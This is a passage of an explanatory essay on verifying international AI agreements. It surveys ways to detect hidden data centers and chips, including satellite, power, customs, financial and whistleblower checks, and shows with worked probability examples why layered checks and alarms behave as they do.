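Another approach is to make hidden chips useless. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would slow down unless they regularly received a licence, which the verifier would grant only after checking the chips' work. Chips already in use generally lack this mechanism, so for several years a verifier would still have to search for hidden sites.

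### Ways to search

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations and a way to evade each. Five of the detection methods do not require the suspected state's permission.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a violator could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment, heat, deliveries of hardware | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
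| Energy monitoring | Unexplained demand for electricity | Disguise the demand, or put the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs data | More chip imports than declared sites need | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff or neighbours know | Keep the project small and secret |

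Researchers already use some of these methods on data centers whose owners make little effort to hide them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how the group uses satellite images to follow construction and then estimates each site's computing power. For US sites, Epoch AI also uses land-use maps and permits for gas turbines, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Power records for a site can be in another jurisdiction. For example, xAI put gas turbines for its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, across the state border in Mississippi.

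Epoch estimates a site's power demand by counting and measuring its cooling fans. TechSpot reports that the estimate can vary by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. This is accurate enough to identify a building as a large data center, but far too rough to draw up a balance of the computing inside. A government hiding a data center also wouldn't publish its permits.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, news reports, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. Their main plan has six layers, each meant to be able to verify an agreement alone. Three are technical and rely on chip security features, network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

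A large secret data center involves builders, guards, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants as well as AI researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Because their government could watch them or tamper with their messages, Baker and colleagues suggest that employers regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. The verifier could show employees declarations about their own work and ask whether the declarations were true. Bringing in every employee would be impractical, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000.

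Intelligence agencies do not need the suspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Harack and colleagues are more cautious about using such methods for AI, because they think states can discover the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and power but cannot reliably find out what the chips are computing.

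MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is the most optimistic about detecting distributed sites. It argues that gathering chips into monitored facilities, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspect sites at short notice would together make it very unlikely that a violator could keep such an operation secret. This conclusion depends heavily on the first measure, which requires knowing where the chips are.

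### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing from a US-China agreement, according to a comment under the group's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, that both governments act competently, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of the diversion. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

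If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, that range is 20,000 to 280,000 of them. At 40 percent utilization, even 20,000 could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks, and 280,000 could do it in about a day.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, puts the hidden share of chips at 1.5 percent and says that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. The chips might not stay hidden that long. How quickly the verifier must find them depends on the purpose of the agreement. A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would require finding them within days or weeks, while an agreement meant only to prevent a decisive lead might allow years.

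To estimate how long a site would stay hidden, a verifier would need to know its chance of finding the site in a given month. If that chance is h and stays constant:

chance that the site is still hidden after t months = (1 − h)ᵗ

With h at 5 percent, the site has an even chance of staying hidden for 13.5 months. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs 29 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would finish before discovery about 95 percent of the time. Catching nine out of ten such clusters before they finished would require an h of about 90 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the nuclear record is little help in choosing a better figure. Most of Iraq's enrichment work went undiscovered for about nine years, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

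### Combining separate checks

Suppose three checks each detect half of all violations, independently of the others. A violation escapes all three with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so together they detect 87.5 percent. Six such checks would detect 98.4 percent. This is the argument for layering checks, which Wasil and colleagues compare to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that each covers the holes in the others.

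The calculation fails if the checks miss the same violations. Suppose a fifth of violations are so well hidden that none of the checks can detect them. If each check still detects half of all violations, it must detect 62.5 percent of the rest. Three checks together detect 0.8 × (1 − 0.375³), or 76 percent, of all violations. More checks of the same kind could not raise that above 80 percent.

| Violations that no check can detect | Detected by each check | Detected by three checks together | Detected by six checks together |
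|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 76% | 79.8% |
| 40% | 50% | 59.7% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" could fail in groups of three. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat all three layers that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies. The three technical layers all focus on AI chips. If a violator could train a dangerous model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, chip locks, network taps and power sensors might all miss it.

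Layers can also reinforce each other, because evading one check often requires more people, who might then expose the project. To some extent, this makes the layers that rely on people strongest where the technical ones are weakest. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to avoid satellites. Few companies know how to do this, and an employee of one of them could report it. Similarly, a network of thousands of consumer devices would probably involve many accomplices.

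Extra layers help only if they cover the route the violator takes. A violator can make a false declaration, declare something prohibited and hope nobody notices, run undeclared work at a known site, or use a hidden site. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole system is about as effective as its weakest part. If inspectors would detect 95 percent of violations at known sites but only 30 percent at hidden ones, a violator who can build a hidden site faces a 30 percent risk of detection. A violator could also combine small violations of different kinds into a large one. To prevent this, they suggest setting the threshold for each kind at, for example, half the amount the agreement is meant to detect.

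### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a verifier uses infrared images to screen 10,000 large buildings, ten of which contain a hidden AI data center. The method flags 90 percent of hidden data centers and 1 percent of other buildings. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged building really contains one:

chance = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 8.3 percent

The method correctly flags nine hidden data centers, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 other buildings. Although that is an error rate of only 1 percent, more than nine out of ten alarms are false because hidden data centers are rare among the buildings screened (a low base rate).

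A second check with the same error rates, such as one based on electricity records, helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first check's. It would flag about eight of the nine real sites among the 109 flagged buildings and only one of the 100 others, so a building flagged twice would have an 89 percent chance of containing a hidden data center. But requiring both flags lowers the share of hidden sites detected from 90 to 81 percent. Investigating every building flagged by either check would detect 99 percent of hidden sites, but the verifier would also have to investigate about 200 buildings that don't contain one.

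False alarms can also share a cause. If 50 of the 100 innocent buildings are cryptocurrency mines, which also run hot and use a lot of electricity, the second check might flag all 50 again. A building flagged twice would then have only a 14 percent chance of containing a hidden AI data center. A better second check would distinguish mines from AI data centers, such as a review of chip delivery records.

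### How reliable are human sources?

These calculations require detection and false alarm rates. The IAEA can estimate its instruments' errors from decades of paired measurements. There is no comparable record for whistleblowers, because violations that nobody reports do not appear in the data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues, but we can't tell from that figure how many frauds stayed secret.

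International agreements also have far fewer known violations than financial markets. Even if a verifier somehow knew that insiders had exposed four out of five violations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the insiders' detection rate would run from about 28 to 99 percent. Epoch AI assumes a similarly wide range, 10 to 80 percent, for the detection rate of chip smuggling.

An alternative is to start from the number of people who know. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models, by Baker and colleagues' count. If n people know about a violation and each independently has a probability p of reporting it within a year:

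chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 287 people and a p of 1 percent, the chance is 94 percent. If p is 0.1 percent, the chance falls to 25 percent, and nobody knows which value of p is closer to the truth. A government would choose people who were unlikely to talk, and could threaten their families. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18 percent even if p is 1 percent. As AI systems take over more research and engineering, a secret project may need fewer people.

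Experts therefore disagree, and they lack the data to settle the matter. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three layers that rely on people would be. Exercises could provide data on some methods. For example, a friendly government could hide a real cluster and time how long satellite analysts took to find it. But an exercise could not reproduce the fear and loyalty that determine whether an insider talks.

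A verifier can still use a range instead of a single figure. If technical checks detect 60 percent of violations and human sources detect between 5 and 80 percent, the combined rate is between 62 and 92 percent, assuming the two are independent. The uncertainty matters most when nobody has come forward, because the verifier then has to decide how strongly the lack of reports suggests compliance. A tip that names a building is easier to handle because inspectors can visit it.

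### Responding to an ambiguous finding

Because there are so many false alarms, the first response has to use few resources. Baker and colleagues suggest steps for responding to a gap in a developer's computing accounts. These steps apply to any ambiguous finding, and they differ in how much they reveal.

| Step | What the verifier does | Cost to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asks the declaring party to explain | Low, though the question may reveal how the verifier learned of the problem |
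| Focused investigation | Takes more samples, interviews more staff and assigns more analysts and satellites to one place | More exposure of one site |
| More intrusive verification | Gets more detailed test results, lets more people see the declarations and may finally read the code itself | High, and no longer confidential once the verifier reads the code |
| Precautionary pause | Demands that some or all declared chips be switched off | Low, but at a high economic cost |

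Baker and colleagues point to the permanent commissions in nuclear arms control, where experts from both sides met to resolve ambiguities. A focused investigation is a greater burden on both sides than this kind of clarification, which gives the declaring party a reason to keep its records in order.

The third step moves gradually from automated tests to human inspection. A test that normally reports only pass or fail could give more detail. The declaring party's own employees would be the first people to examine its declarations, since some may already have access through a whistleblower programme. The verifier would read the code only as a last resort, because its staff cannot forget what they learn.

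War on the Rocks argues that this tension gets worse as verification improves. Each additional check may expose strategically valuable information, and limiting the exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks. Better AI analysis also lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same data. A government may therefore refuse a request either to hide a violation or to protect a legitimate secret.

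Switching off declared chips stops any violation on them but does not affect a hidden data center. To check a suspected hidden site, the verifier needs access to the building. Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice challenge inspections like those the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can conduct. If the government refuses, as North Korea did in 1993, the verifier may never learn what is inside. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal a violation, so the other parties could respond without first proving that the site contained chips.
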